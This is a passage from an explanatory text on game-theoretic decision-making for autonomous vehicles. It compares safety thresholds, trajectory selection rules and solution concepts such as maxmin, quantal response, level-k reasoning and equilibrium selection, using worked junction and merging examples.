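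With a weighted sum, the car turns if the weight on safety is below 39%. With a safety threshold γ, it turns only if γ is below −0.9, a level at which the driver accepts almost any danger. If γ is between −0.9 and 0.5, the payoff is the progress score of 0.1 for waiting and the safety score of −0.9 for turning, so the car waits. If γ is 0.5 or above, both payoffs are safety scores, and waiting still has the higher one.

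The threshold has its own flaw, because it leads to safety scores being compared with progress scores. Suppose γ is 0.5. An outcome with a safety score of 0.45 is below the threshold, so its payoff is 0.45, while an outcome with a safety score of 0.9 and a progress score of 0.1 is above it and gets a payoff of only 0.1. The driver therefore prefers the less safe outcome. This cannot happen if γ is no higher than the lowest possible progress score. In Sarkar and Czarnecki's utility, progress runs from 0 to 1, so a γ of 0, which corresponds to exactly the safe gap, avoids the problem.

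Uncertainty also makes strict rankings difficult, because a moving AV can almost never reduce the probability of a collision to exactly zero. If the planner ranks that probability first, the AV will stand still to avoid a risk of one in a billion, which recreates the freezing robot problem. A strict ranking therefore needs a risk threshold below which the planner treats two options as equally safe.

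Many driving objectives fall between safety and progress. Lee and colleagues allow any number of ranked objectives and a different ranking for each road user. In their highway example, an ambulance ranks reaching its goal above obeying the speed limit, and the car ahead ranks them in the opposite order. Avoiding a collision is a constraint on both. In the solution, the ambulance slows down to avoid hitting the car, and the car briefly exceeds the speed limit to avoid being hit.

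Traffic law often doesn't say which of two duties comes first, so regulators usually don't provide enough information for a complete ranking. Lercher and colleagues allow objectives to remain unranked. Their tests involve ships, but they illustrate the idea with two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Both robots must avoid a collision above all. They must also keep some clearance and stay inside a marked area, but neither of these duties outranks the other. A robot that leaves the area to keep its clearance has therefore done neither better nor worse than one that stays inside and passes too close. Regulators can later add priorities, and Lercher and colleagues prove that this can remove equilibria but never create new ones. With a weighted sum, by contrast, changing one weight can produce behaviour that nobody approved.

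When a hierarchical game uses a ranked utility, the manoeuvre level receives a list of scores for each road user instead of one number. Rules that only compare outcomes, such as best response, can use ranked lists directly, but if some objectives are unranked, two manoeuvres may not be comparable. Quantal response, in which larger errors are less likely, depends on how much better one option is than another, which a ranking alone does not provide.

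### Which trajectories enter the game

Each manoeuvre allows infinitely many trajectories. Sarkar and Czarnecki choose end points from a grid of positions and speeds that an ordinary car can reach comfortably, and join them to the car's current position with smooth curves. They assume that drivers consider only a few of these, an idea they take from the economists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who modelled people as imagining a few examples of what others might do. They compare several ways of choosing the examples:

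- One prototype for each manoeuvre, which follows the centre of the lane with acceleration that changes only in steps.
- The prototype and the extremes, which give nine trajectories. They combine three paths, out to the edges of the lane, with three speed profiles, out to the highest and lowest speeds that the manoeuvre allows.
- The prototype and random variations around it. Their end points follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction and 1 metre per second in speed.

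A pair of manoeuvres has a single leaf if each manoeuvre has one prototype trajectory. With nine trajectories per manoeuvre, two road users have 81 leaves for each pair, or 324 for the four pairs in the right turn on red.

The players are in the same game only if they all consider the same trajectories. This is a reasonable assumption for the prototype and the extremes, which follow from the layout of the road and the limits of the vehicles. With random variations, each driver would have to know exactly which ones the other had considered. Sarkar calls this requirement restrictive and includes random variations only for comparison.

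Including extreme trajectories adds leaves and can also change the payoff. Suppose the human's slowing trajectories include one that brakes so late that the cars almost touch. That trajectory lowers the AV's worst case for turning by the same amount whether one driver in ten brakes like that or one in a million. Rules that use only the best or worst case are therefore very sensitive to where the designer sets the limits on the trajectories.

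### From a trajectory game to a cell value

Sarkar and Czarnecki take the cell value from the pure-strategy solution of the trajectory game. If that solution is a*ᵢ₂ for road user i and a*₋ᵢ₂ for everyone else, the cell value for i is

Vᵢ(aᵢ₁, a₋ᵢ₁) = uᵢ(a*ᵢ₂, a*₋ᵢ₂).

The value of a pair of manoeuvres depends on the rule used to pick the solution of its trajectory game. In an invented game for the pair (turn, slow), the AV can turn briskly or gently, and the human can brake hard or lightly. A brisk turn clears the lane sooner than a gentle one, so light braking is enough. Each cell lists the AV's utility first.

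| AV | Brake hard | Brake lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Brisk turn** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| **Gentle turn** | 0.6, 0.2 | −0.4, −0.2 |

Suppose the AV leads and the human chooses the best response to its trajectory. If the AV turns briskly, the human brakes lightly to get 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the AV gets 0.3. If the AV turns gently, the human brakes hard to get 0.2 instead of −0.2, and the AV gets 0.6. The AV therefore turns gently, and the cell value is (0.6, 0.2).

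In a Nash equilibrium, neither road user can adapt to the other's trajectory in this way. A brisk turn gives the AV a higher payoff than a gentle one whether the human brakes hard or lightly, and the human's best response to it is to brake lightly, so the cell value is (0.3, 0.4). Under maxmax, each road user picks the action with the highest best-case payoff. For the AV, this is 0.8 for a brisk turn and 0.6 for a gentle one, and for the human it is 0.2 for hard braking and 0.4 for light braking, so they choose the same trajectories as in the Nash equilibrium.

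Under maxmin, each player picks the action with the best worst case. For the AV, the worst cases are 0.3 for a brisk turn and −0.4 for a gentle one. For the human, they are 0.1 for hard braking and −0.2 for light braking. The AV therefore turns briskly and the human brakes hard, which gives a cell value of (0.8, 0.1).

To complete the manoeuvre game, let (wait, keep going) be worth (0.5, 0.7), (wait, slow) be worth (0.2, 0.1) and (turn, keep going) be worth (−0.8, −0.8). If the AV also leads in this game, it expects the human to keep going when the AV waits, which gives the AV 0.5. When the AV turns, it expects the human to slow down, because the human would get −0.8 by keeping going. The AV should therefore turn if (turn, slow) is worth more than 0.5 to it.

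| Rule in the trajectory game | Trajectories | Cell value (AV, human) | Manoeuvre of a leading AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's best response to a leading AV | Gentle turn, hard braking | 0.6, 0.2 | Turn |
| Nash equilibrium or maxmax | Brisk turn, light braking | 0.3, 0.4 | Wait |
| Maxmin | Brisk turn, hard braking | 0.8, 0.1 | Turn |

The rule for choosing trajectories thus decides the manoeuvre, although the leaf utilities are unchanged. The cautious rule, maxmin, gives the AV its highest value, and the optimistic rule gives it its lowest. The AV gains under maxmin because the human brakes hard in case the AV turns gently, but the AV turns briskly. The AV cannot count on the resulting 0.8, since a brisk turn guarantees it only 0.3, the worst-case utility that led it to choose that trajectory. If the designer passed this guaranteed utility up to the manoeuvre level instead, the AV would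 wait.

The 0.6 under the human's best response is unreliable for a different reason. It requires the AV to keep to a gentle turn after the human has begun to brake hard, even though a brisk turn would then give it 0.8. An AV that replans every second may well switch to the brisk turn, and a human who expects this has no reason to brake hard.

The choice of prototype can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the designer uses the gentle turn as the prototype for turning and light braking as the prototype for slowing, the cell value is (−0.4, −0.2) and the AV waits. If the designer uses hard braking as the prototype for slowing instead, the AV turns.

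Sarkar and Czarnecki use only maxmax and maxmin in their trajectory games. In four of the five kinds of model they tested, switching between the two rules made a statistically significant difference to how closely the recorded drivers followed the predicted manoeuvres. The difference was much smaller than the effect of the situation, such as whether the traffic light was red. Apparently, few cases at real intersections are as finely balanced as the invented one.

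### Ties

Sometimes the follower has several equally good responses. If the human in the trajectory game got 0.2 instead of −0.2 from braking lightly after a gentle turn, the human would have no reason to prefer braking hard, which also gives 0.2. But the AV would still get 0.6 if the human braked hard and −0.4 if the human braked lightly.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The AV can then count on hard braking, and the cell value stays at (0.6, 0.2), so the AV turns. If the AV assumes that the follower will break ties against it, a gentle turn is worth −0.4 and a brisk turn is worth 0.3. The cell value becomes (0.3, 0.4), so the AV waits.

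*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) adopts the strong version for small model cars tested at a crossing, but its published algorithm does not implement it. The algorithm goes through the follower's actions one by one and replaces the current choice only if the next action has a strictly lower cost for the follower. In a tie, it therefore keeps whichever action came first in the list, without checking the leader's cost. In the example, an AV with this algorithm would turn if the list began with hard braking and wait if it began with light braking.

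Exact ties are uncommon when utilities depend on measured distances, but they are more likely where the utility function is flat. In Sarkar and Czarnecki's function, for example, every trajectory of 100 metres or more has the same progress term. Near-ties are also a problem because the AV only estimates the human's utilities. It predicts hard braking if its estimate for light braking is 0.19, but light braking if the estimate is 0.21. An error of 0.02 in the human's utility can therefore change the AV's own payoff from a gentle turn by a full point. A careful planner would check the AV's payoff against every response that is nearly the best for the human.

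When a trajectory game has several solutions under one rule, a designer can keep just one to avoid tracking them all. In his illustration, Sarkar keeps the maxmin solution with the highest sum of utilities. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) similarly judges equilibria in general by their social cost, which is the sum of all the players' costs. An equilibrium can be easy to compute and still have a high social cost.

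Choosing the highest sum is convenient, but it assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that strangers will settle on the outcome that is best for them jointly. It can also leave the trajectory games with no effect on which manoeuvre is chosen. In the invented manoeuvre game, (turn, slow) and (wait, keep going) are both Nash equilibria under every rule in the table. The utilities of (turn, slow) add up to 0.8, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the rule, and those of (wait, keep going) add up to 1.2. An AV that chose the equilibrium with the highest sum would therefore wait under every rule.

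When two equilibria are equally good, summing the payoffs can't determine which one to choose. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) describes two cars with two such pairs of trajectories and has the players agree beforehand on "rules of the road" for choosing between them. Racing teams can make such an agreement, and traffic law partly serves the same purpose on public roads. But the law rarely specifies how hard to brake, so it helps more with choosing manoeuvres than with choosing trajectories.

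### Simulating each pair instead

Many planners fill the payoff matrix without solving any trajectory games. They simulate one outcome for each pair of actions and score it. The lane-merging planner of Zhang and colleagues treats the AV as one player and all the surrounding vehicles as the other. The AV chooses a gap in the traffic and whether to keep its lane, change lanes or edge towards the next lane to see how others react. The surrounding vehicles either yield or assert themselves. For each pair, the planner works in steps:

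1. It simulates the AV with simple controllers that steer it towards the chosen gap.
2. It simulates the other vehicles with a car-following model, a formula for how a driver adjusts speed to the vehicle in front. The formula includes an imaginary copy of the merging AV in their lane. A parameter controls how far away the copy seems, and so how readily they yield.
3. It adds up costs for collisions, deviations from the desired speed, jerky acceleration and distance from the desired lane, and enters the totals in the matrix.

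This resembles the method with one prototype for each manoeuvre, since each cell rests on a single pair of trajectories. However, a prototype depends only on the driver's own manoeuvre, whereas a simulated driver who is yielding will brake harder if the AV cuts in closer. The car-following model replaces the human's best response inside the cell. It needs far less computation than a trajectory game and can reproduce habits that no utility function captures. But the simulated drivers do not weigh alternatives, so the cell value is only as accurate as the car-following formula.

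Zhang and colleagues also include their forecast of the other drivers' actions in the payoffs, by multiplying the surrounding vehicles' cost for each action by one minus the estimated probability of that action. Suppose yielding costs those vehicles 10 and asserting themselves costs 4, but their recent movements suggest an 80% chance that they will yield. The adjusted costs are 0.2 × 10 = 2 for yielding and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for asserting themselves, so the planner predicts that they will yield. With this adjustment, the planner can use observed behaviour to correct a poor estimate of what drivers want, but the payoffs no longer measure only how good an outcome is for the other drivers. If several Nash equilibria remain, the planner picks the one with the lowest social cost, which includes the adjusted costs.

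Kataria and colleagues simulate even less. Each action in their matrix is a constant acceleration, and they calculate each entry by simulating both cars for 1.5 seconds in 0.1-second steps. They have no separate level of manoeuvres, so a car yields by choosing to brake. The collision cost at each step is tanh(β(d_safe − distance)) + 1, where tanh is another S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and β controls its steepness. The cost is close to 0 for distant cars, 1 at the safe distance and never more than 2.

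That cost is also capped, since 15 steps can add up to at most 30 before weighting. It accumulates over time, so it also depends on how long the cars stay close. Two cars that keep exactly the safe distance for the full 1.5 seconds incur a cost of 15, which can be higher than the cost of a brief collision between cars that are otherwise far apart. Sarkar and Czarnecki avoid this by using only the smallest gap, but their function then gives the same value to a momentary close pass and five seconds of tailgating at the same distance.

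## How solution concepts choose an action from the same payoffs

Once every pair of manoeuvres has a payoff, a planner needs a solution concept to choose actions from the payoffs. In the right-turn matrix, one car turns onto a road while another drives straight along it. With the same payoffs, the turning car waits under some concepts and goes under others, and under some the two cars collide.

### Best cases and worst cases

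The simplest concepts use only a driver's own utilities. Under maxmax, player i chooses the action aᵢ with the highest value of max uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where the maximum is over the other players' possible actions a₋ᵢ. Maxmin uses the minimum instead, so the player chooses the action with the best worst-case utility.

| Action | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Turning car: stop | 0.6 | 0 |
| Turning car: rolling stop | 0.75 | 0.4 |
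| Turning car: proceed | 1 | −1 |
| Straight-through car: speed up | 0.75 | −1 |
| Straight-through car: slow down | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Straight-through car: maintain | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If both drivers use maxmax, they play (proceed, speed up) and crash, because each counts on the other to give way. If both use maxmin, they play (rolling stop, slow down) and avoid a crash, but neither action is a best response to the other. The turning car could raise its payoff from 0.75 to 1 by proceeding, and the straight-through car could raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.5 by speeding up. If both drivers switch, they crash.

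Maxmin can also delay everyone unnecessarily. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an AV approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The AV can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. Under maxmin, the AV stops and the family waits.

The choice of solution concept matters less when the drivers want the same outcome. Sarkar calls a game pure coordination if one combination of actions gives every player their highest utility. Most concepts then lead to that combination, though maxmin is the main exception. Sarkar built games from recordings of roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, using utilities with a safety threshold, and almost all met his test. With more than two players, however, the test requires only that a player share a favourite outcome with at least one other.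 The right-turn matrix is harder because each driver wants to go first.

### Noisy best responses

Real drivers don't always choose their best option, and a model that rules out mistakes will call some observed actions impossible. Quantal response allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. In its usual form, the logit, the probability that player i chooses aᵢ is

P(aᵢ) = exp(λuᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

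where the sum runs over all of the player's actions a′ᵢ and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

Suppose the turning driver expects the other car to speed up. Stopping is then worth 0.6, a rolling stop 0.4 and proceeding −1.

| Precision λ | Stop | Rolling stop | Proceed | Proceeds once in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
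| 1 | 49% | 41% | 10% | 10 encounters |
| 4 | 69% | 31% | 0.11% | 870 encounters |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% | 4,100 encounters |
| 6 | 77% | 23% | 0.005% | 19,000 encounters |

Raising the precision λ from 4 to 6 changes the share of drivers who stop by only eight percentage points, but it reduces the predicted rate of pulling out in front of an accelerating car by a factor of 22. Stopping and proceeding differ in utility by 1.6, so the odds of proceeding rather than stopping are exp(−1.6λ), and each extra unit of precision divides those odds by about five.

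This makes quantal response a weak basis for estimating crash rates. Suppose the true precision is 5 and a researcher observes 250 such encounters. Nearly all drivers will stop or make a rolling stop, and the 95% margin of error on the estimated precision will be about 1.3 in either direction. The researcher can describe this ordinary behaviour well, but the predicted rate of proceeding, which is the dangerous action, is more than 50 times as high at the lower end of that range as at the upper end.

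The utility assigned to a crash matters just as much. At a precision of 1, lowering the crash utility in the matrix from −1 to −10 reduces the probability of proceeding from 10% to about 0.001%. Multiplying every utility by ten and dividing the precision λ by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, so precisions from models with different utility scales are not directly comparable.

### Reasoning in levels

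Quantal response requires a belief about what the other driver will do. Level-k reasoning supplies one by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player does not reason about others and, in the standard version, chooses at random. A level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

Sarkar and Czarnecki consider random choice unrealistic for drivers, so their level-0 drivers use maxmax or maxmin. These rules still count as level 0 because a driver can follow them without considering anyone else's utilities. The table shows the actions chosen in the right-turn game when both drivers reason at the same level and make no errors. The turning car's action is listed first.

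| Level-0 rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any actions | Rolling stop, maintain | Rolling stop, speed up |
| Maxmax | Proceed, speed up | Stop, slow down | Proceed, speed up |
| Maxmin | Rolling stop, slow down | Proceed, speed up | Stop, slow down |

If level-0 drivers boldly follow maxmax, a level-1 driver expects the other car to go and therefore waits. Sarkar gives this as the main reason a level-1 planner behaved conservatively in his simulations. If level-0 drivers cautiously follow maxmin, a level-1 driver expects the other car to hold back and therefore goes, so two level-1 drivers who meet will crash.

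With either rule, the actions keep alternating between both cars waiting and both going as the drivers' level of reasoning rises. With random level-0 drivers, the actions settle at (stop, speed up) from level 3 onwards. The drivers also coordinate if level 0 uses maxmax and one driver reasons exactly one level above the other, but strangers cannot arrange that.

Sarkar and Czarnecki add logit noise to these models. The precision parameter measures how consistently a driver follows a rule, so higher precision makes a driver more dangerous if the rule is reckless. For a level-0 driver who uses maxmax, they use each action's best-case utility in the logit formula instead of its utility against a particular opponent. A turning driver of this kind proceeds 41% of the time at a precision of 1 and 70% at a precision of 5.

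The population can also mix levels. If a share α of drivers is at level 0 and the rest are at level 1, the predicted probability of an action is

P(aᵢ) = α P₀(aᵢ) + (1 − α) P₁(aᵢ),

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities for the two levels. The level-1 drivers assume that level-0 drivers follow their rule without errors. With maxmax, a precision of 5 and half of the drivers at each level, about 35% of turning drivers proceed. Nearly all of them are level-0 drivers, since a level-1 driver expects the other car to speed up and proceeds only 0.02% of the time. The assumed share of level-0 drivers can thus affect the predicted danger even more than the precision does.

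Sarkar accepts that a driver might follow a simple level-0 rule for a single decision, but sees no clear reason why human drivers would stick to one throughout an encounter while they watch the other car react.

### Trusting others to obey the rules

In another of Sarkar's models, a driver believes that everyone else will obey the traffic rules and chooses a response with logit noise. The formula is the same as for quantal response, except that the others' actions a₋ᵢ are replaced by the actions the rules require in the current situation. The driver obeys the rules only when doing so gives a higher payoff.

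In the right-turn game, the straight-through car has right of way. If the turning driver assumes from this that the other car will maintain its speed, the best response is a rolling stop. The straight-through driver expects the turning car to stop, and so speeds up. The result is (rolling stop, speed up), with payoffs of 0.4 and 0.5. Stopping would have given the turning driver 0.6, but that driver had no reason to expect the other car to accelerate.

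Drivers using this model don't need a chain of reasoning about what others think, and two strangers can both use it because they learned the same rules. It also takes less computation, because a driver who knows which manoeuvre the rules require of the other car has to solve the trajectory games only for that manoeuvre, which in this matrix means three cells instead of nine. But the straight-through driver speeds up only because they trust the turning driver to follow the rules, and gets −1 if the turning car proceeds.

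### Choosing between two equilibria

The right-turn game has two pure Nash equilibria, (stop, speed up) and (proceed, slow down), so a planner that uses Nash equilibrium also needs a way to choose between them. Most of the games Sarkar built from recorded traffic had a single pure equilibrium, but a significant number had more than one.

Payoff dominance, the most obvious criterion, favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Sarkar illustrates it with a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. If the turning car goes and the oncoming car slows down, each gets 1. If the turning car waits and the oncoming car speeds up, each gets 0.3. Both pairs of actions are equilibria, and the first is better for both drivers. It is also riskier, because a driver who relies on it loses 2 if the other driver doesn't follow it, compared with a loss of 0.7 for a driver who relies on the second.

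Sarkar checked whether recorded drivers had chosen the safer or the better equilibrium in games where the two differed. They mostly chose the better one under 22 of the ways he constructed the games, and the safer one under 12. When he combined safety and progress as a weighted sum, they always chose the better one. However, he had estimated the weights from drivers' choices by assuming those choices were optimal, which may have raised the utility of whatever drivers tended to do.

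Payoff dominance cannot settle the right-turn game, because each equilibrium is better for a different driver. Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced, compares how much the players stand to lose. For two players with two actions each, one multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates. Leaving aside the rolling stop and maintaining speed, the products are:

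- For (stop, speed up), the turning car loses 1.6 by proceeding and the other car loses 0.65 by slowing down, so the product is 1.04.
- For (proceed, slow down), the turning car loses 1 by stopping and the other car loses 1.2 by speeding up, so the product is 1.2.

Risk dominance narrowly favours (proceed, slow down), in which the car with right of way gives way, because speeding up is slightly riskier for the straight-through driver than proceeding is for the turning driver. The straight-through driver should speed up only if at least 65% sure that the turning car will stop, while the turning driver needs to be only 62% sure that the other car will slow down.

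The two criteria sometimes agree. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) considers large populations that play symmetric two-action games and revise their choices with some noise. If one equilibrium has the higher payoff and also protects better against a mismatch, the population settles on it in the long run, whether its members seek risk or avoid it. This result does not apply to the right-turn game, where neither equilibrium gives both drivers a higher payoff.

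Drivers can also rely on convention. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses game theory to rank AI systems, gives the example of which side of the road to drive on. Left and right are both equilibria, but everyone has to pick the same one. Right of way is a similar convention for junctions. Here it selects (stop, speed up), the opposite of what risk dominance selects. An AV that followed risk dominance would therefore pull out in front of drivers who were relying on the law.

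A convention works only if all players follow the same one and it gives them different roles. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers two vehicles that meet in a narrow street, where one must pull into a waiting area to let the other pass. A fixed priority rule fails if the other vehicle uses a different rule. It also fails if both vehicles run identical software and both claim priority or both give way.

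They instead leave the choice open until the encounter. Each vehicle has an "opinion", a number representing how far it leans towards one solution or the other, which it updates as it observes the other vehicle. Beyond a certain level of attention, a neutral opinion becomes unstable, so a small difference in how the vehicles move tips them towards the same solution. Qi and colleagues establish conditions under which this works even for two vehicles with the same strategy. However, it requires the other vehicle to carry out one of the acceptable solutions, which a distracted driver may not do.

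Some planners switch to another method when a game has several equilibria. The planner in *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model for Interaction-Aware Decision-Making in Automated Driving* (2026) first checks for a dominant strategy, then for a pure Nash equilibrium. If there is no pure Nash equilibrium, or more than one, it uses a separate solver based on quantum game theory. This guarantees the AV an answer, but the human in the other car has not run the same solver and may settle on a different equilibrium.

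### Errors around an equilibrium

Sarkar and Czarnecki also combine pure Nash equilibrium with quantal errors. They first find all the pure equilibria of the manoeuvre game, then calculate how much utility a driver would lose by choosing each action instead of the equilibrium action while the others kept to the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, they use the smallest loss for each action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−λ × loss).

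In the right-turn game, stopping and proceeding both have a loss of zero for the turning car, because each belongs to an equilibrium. A rolling stop has losses of 0.2 and 0.25 relative to the two equilibria, so its loss is the smaller value, 0.2. At a precision of 5, the turning car stops 42% of the time, makes a rolling stop 16% of the time and proceeds 42% of the time. By the same calculation, the straight-through car speeds up 44% of the time. If the drivers choose independently, they play (proceed, speed up) in more than 18% of encounters. Higher precision makes this bad outcome more common, and its share approaches 25% as errors disappear.

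Taking the smallest loss makes sense for judging recorded behaviour, because an observer who sees a driver proceed cannot know which equilibrium the driver had in mind. But it can badly mispredict how two drivers will behave together, because it counts a driver's action as no mistake if it belongs to any equilibrium, even when the other driver's action does not belong to the same one.

In quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from economics, each player makes a quantal response to the other's actual probabilities, errors included, and the two sets of probabilities must be consistent with each other. This requires each player to know the other's precision. Sarkar and Czarnecki's version assumes less about strangers who meet at a junction, because drivers reason as if others made no errors, and each driver's precision affects only that driver's own choices.

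The difference in the predictions is large. The table shows the turning car's choices at a precision of 5.

| Concept | Stop | Rolling stop | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash with quantal errors | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 53% | 47% | 0.06% |

In the quantal response equilibrium, the straight-through car speeds up 71% of the time, and the turning driver takes this into account. Gradually raising the precision from zero moves the equilibrium from random choice towards (stop, speed up), so it also selects between the two pure equilibria. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* follows such a path in a different game with many equilibria and finds that it leads to a risk-dominant one.

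In the right-turn game, the path ends at the equilibrium that the product test rejected. The test left out the two intermediate actions, which change the result. When choices are still noisy, the turning car's most likely action is a rolling stop, and the best response to a rolling stop is to speed up. Adding a cautious manoeuvre to the list can therefore change which of the other manoeuvres the model predicts, even if hardly anyone uses the new one in the end.

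### A simple rule for trajectories, a strategic one for manoeuvres

In most of their models, Sarkar and Czarnecki pair maxmax or maxmin for trajectories with a strategic concept for manoeuvres. The two simple rules take less computation and require less knowledge of the other driver. To predict a strategic choice of trajectory, an AV would have to know how much the other driver dislikes braking at 3 metres per second squared compared with 2. With maxmax or maxmin, it can at least choose its own trajectory without that information.

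The psychological argument for the split is that people find manoeuvres easier to reason about than trajectories. This is plausible, but the recordings do not test it directly, because they show only what drivers did, and drivers who reasoned differently could have acted the same way.

The main objection is that the two levels can contradict each other. Suppose all nine cells of the right-turn matrix were trajectories beneath a single pair of manoeuvres. Maxmax would give that pair a value of −1 for both drivers, and maxmin would give it 0.75 and 0.2. Under maxmax, strategic drivers at the upper level would then avoid the pair because of a crash that they would have foreseen and prevented had they also reasoned strategically about trajectories. The model assumes that the same driver, at the same moment, predicts others well when choosing a manoeuvre but doesn't try to predict them when choosing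 a trajectory.

The choice of rule for valuing a cell matters more when the payoffs within the cell vary widely. A manoeuvre usually restricts its trajectories enough that they have similar outcomes, so any reasonable rule gives a similar cell value. A designer can check this by replacing the cell value with the highest and then the lowest utility in the cell. If the chosen manoeuvre stays the same, the simple rule is good enough. If it changes, that cell is worth solving more carefully, and the planner can use the simple rule for the other cells.

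### Predicting a driver and choosing for the AV

A solution concept that predicts people well can be a bad way to choose an AV's actions, because a good prediction includes people's mistakes and an AV has no reason to copy them. If an AV in the turning car's position drew its actions from the quantal response formula at a precision of 5, it would pull out in front of an accelerating car about 245 times in every million such encounters. Sarkar points out that an AV must in any case carry out one definite action at a time.

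The usual solution is to model the human with the noisy concept and have the AV choose its best action against the resulting probabilities. The AV's choice then depends on the precision it assumes, and assuming a more erratic human can make the AV less cautious. Suppose the human in the straight-through car expects the AV to stop and responds with logit noise. At a precision of 5, the human speeds up 75% of the time, and the AV does best to stop, with an expected payoff of 0.50 compared with 0.43 for a rolling stop. At a precision of 1, the human speeds up only 43% of the time and often slows down or maintains speed, so the AV does best with a rolling stop, with an expected payoff of 0.51 compared with 0.33 for stopping.

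The utility assigned to a crash also affects the choice. If the AV expects the human to slow down but allows for some chance that they will speed up, proceeding is better than a rolling stop unless that chance exceeds 15%, which is far too high a risk to accept in practice. If the crash utility were −100 instead of −1, the threshold would be about 0.25%.

Lanzetti and colleagues build this caution into the equilibrium. In their street-crossing game, (maintain, wait) is a Nash equilibrium and the one the AV prefers, but if the family crosses anyway, the AV gets −50 and the family −100. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player prepares for the worst behaviour within a set distance of what the other is expected to do. A distance of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a very large distance gives maxmin. In between, the AV decelerates while the family waits, which lowers payoffs only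 slightly and leaves room for an emergency manoeuvre. This outcome is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a maxmin solution. Quantal response equilibrium also has an adjustable parameter, but lowering it moves the players towards random choice, which gives them no protection. The AV's designer still has to choose the distance, and the human will not know what it is.

Sarkar approaches the same problem by treating the human's solution concept as unknown. The AV keeps a list of possible models, such as level-1 reasoning and two kinds of equilibrium, and removes any that are inconsistent with the human's actions so far. It then values each of its own actions at the lowest payoff predicted by any remaining model. This is less conservative than maxmin because the AV ignores human behaviour that none of the remaining models predicts.

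However, if one model allows the human several actions, the procedure optimistically counts only the one that is best for the AV. Suppose Nash play is the only model left in the right-turn game. The human may then speed up or slow down, since both are equilibrium actions. The procedure gives proceeding a score of 1, as if the human were certain to slow down, so the AV pulls out.

Sarkar tested the procedure in simulations of three dangerous situations, with drivers who ranged from very cautious to very reckless. It reached the intended outcome more often than the equilibrium models did. No model produced a crash when a car pulled out of a parking space or cleared an intersection as the light changed. In late merges just before an intersection, 5.3% of runs with his procedure ended in a crash, compared with 2.6% for a standard level-1 model and 0.7% for the safer of the two equilibrium models.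 Drivers in the equilibrium models knew exactly how much risk the others would accept, an advantage that no AV has on the road.

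## Reasoning backwards over several seconds

In the games described so far, each road user picks a manoeuvre and a trajectory and follows them until the next round of planning. Real drivers also react to each other in the meantime. A driver who sees another car drift towards the lane marking may slow down, and the other driver can then complete the merge or abandon it. Fisac and colleagues designed their 2018 planner around these reactions. They also call it hierarchical, but its two levels cover different spans of time, whereas the levels of Sarkar and Czarnecki's tree are manoeuvres and trajectories.

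The upper level, the strategic planner, treats the encounter as a game and looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, with a crude model of how cars move. The lower level, the tactical planner, looks only half a second ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, with a detailed model of steering and acceleration. It chooses the AV's actual movements. On its own, it would ignore everything beyond its half-second, so Fisac and colleagues add a value from the strategic game to the score of each short plan:

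score = rewards over the next 0.5 seconds + V(state at the end of the plan)

A reward is the utility a driver gains in one step, and V is the total reward the AV can expect from the strategic game if the game starts in that state. A short plan that ends beside an open gap therefore scores higher than an equally smooth one that ends behind a slow car. The AV uses the strategic game only to get these values and never carries out the game's actions.

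### How values pass back in time

The strategic planner represents possible situations as a grid of states, each of which specifies the cars' positions and speeds relative to each other. It starts at the end of the five seconds, where it sets all further value to zero, and works back. At each step, it does the following for every state in the grid:

1. Take one action that the AV could choose, such as accelerating or moving left.
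2. For each possible reply by the human, add the human's immediate reward to the human's value in the state that would follow.
3. Convert these totals into probabilities with the logit formula of quantal response, so that better replies are more likely.
4. Calculate the AV's immediate reward plus its next value for each reply, and average the results using these probabilities.
5. Repeat this for the AV's other actions and keep the action with the highest average. Store the resulting values for both drivers, then move half a second earlier.

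In symbols, the AV's value in state s at step k is

V(s, k) = maxₐ Σₕ P(h | s, a) [r(s, a, h) + V(s′, k + 1)],

where a is the AV's action, h is the human's reply, r is the AV's immediate reward and s′ is the next state. This method is called dynamic programming. It is backward induction with the results stored for every state, so the planner can look them up later.

A small example with invented payoffs shows the procedure. An AV wants to merge in front of a human driver in the next lane. In the first half-second, the human either slows down or keeps the same speed. In the next half-second, the AV either merges or stays in its lane.

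| Human's action | AV's action | AV's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | Merge | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ease off | Stay | 0 | 0.2 |
| Keep speed | Merge | −1 | −1 |
| Keep speed | Stay | 0 | 0.5 |

The AV moves last, so the calculation begins with its choice. It merges if the human has eased off and stays if the human has kept speed. The human expects 0.3 from easing off and 0.5 from keeping speed, so a perfectly rational human keeps speed. At a precision of 1, the human eases off 45% of the time, and the calculation passes back values of 0.45 for the AV and 0.41 for the human.

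### Feedback and open-loop play

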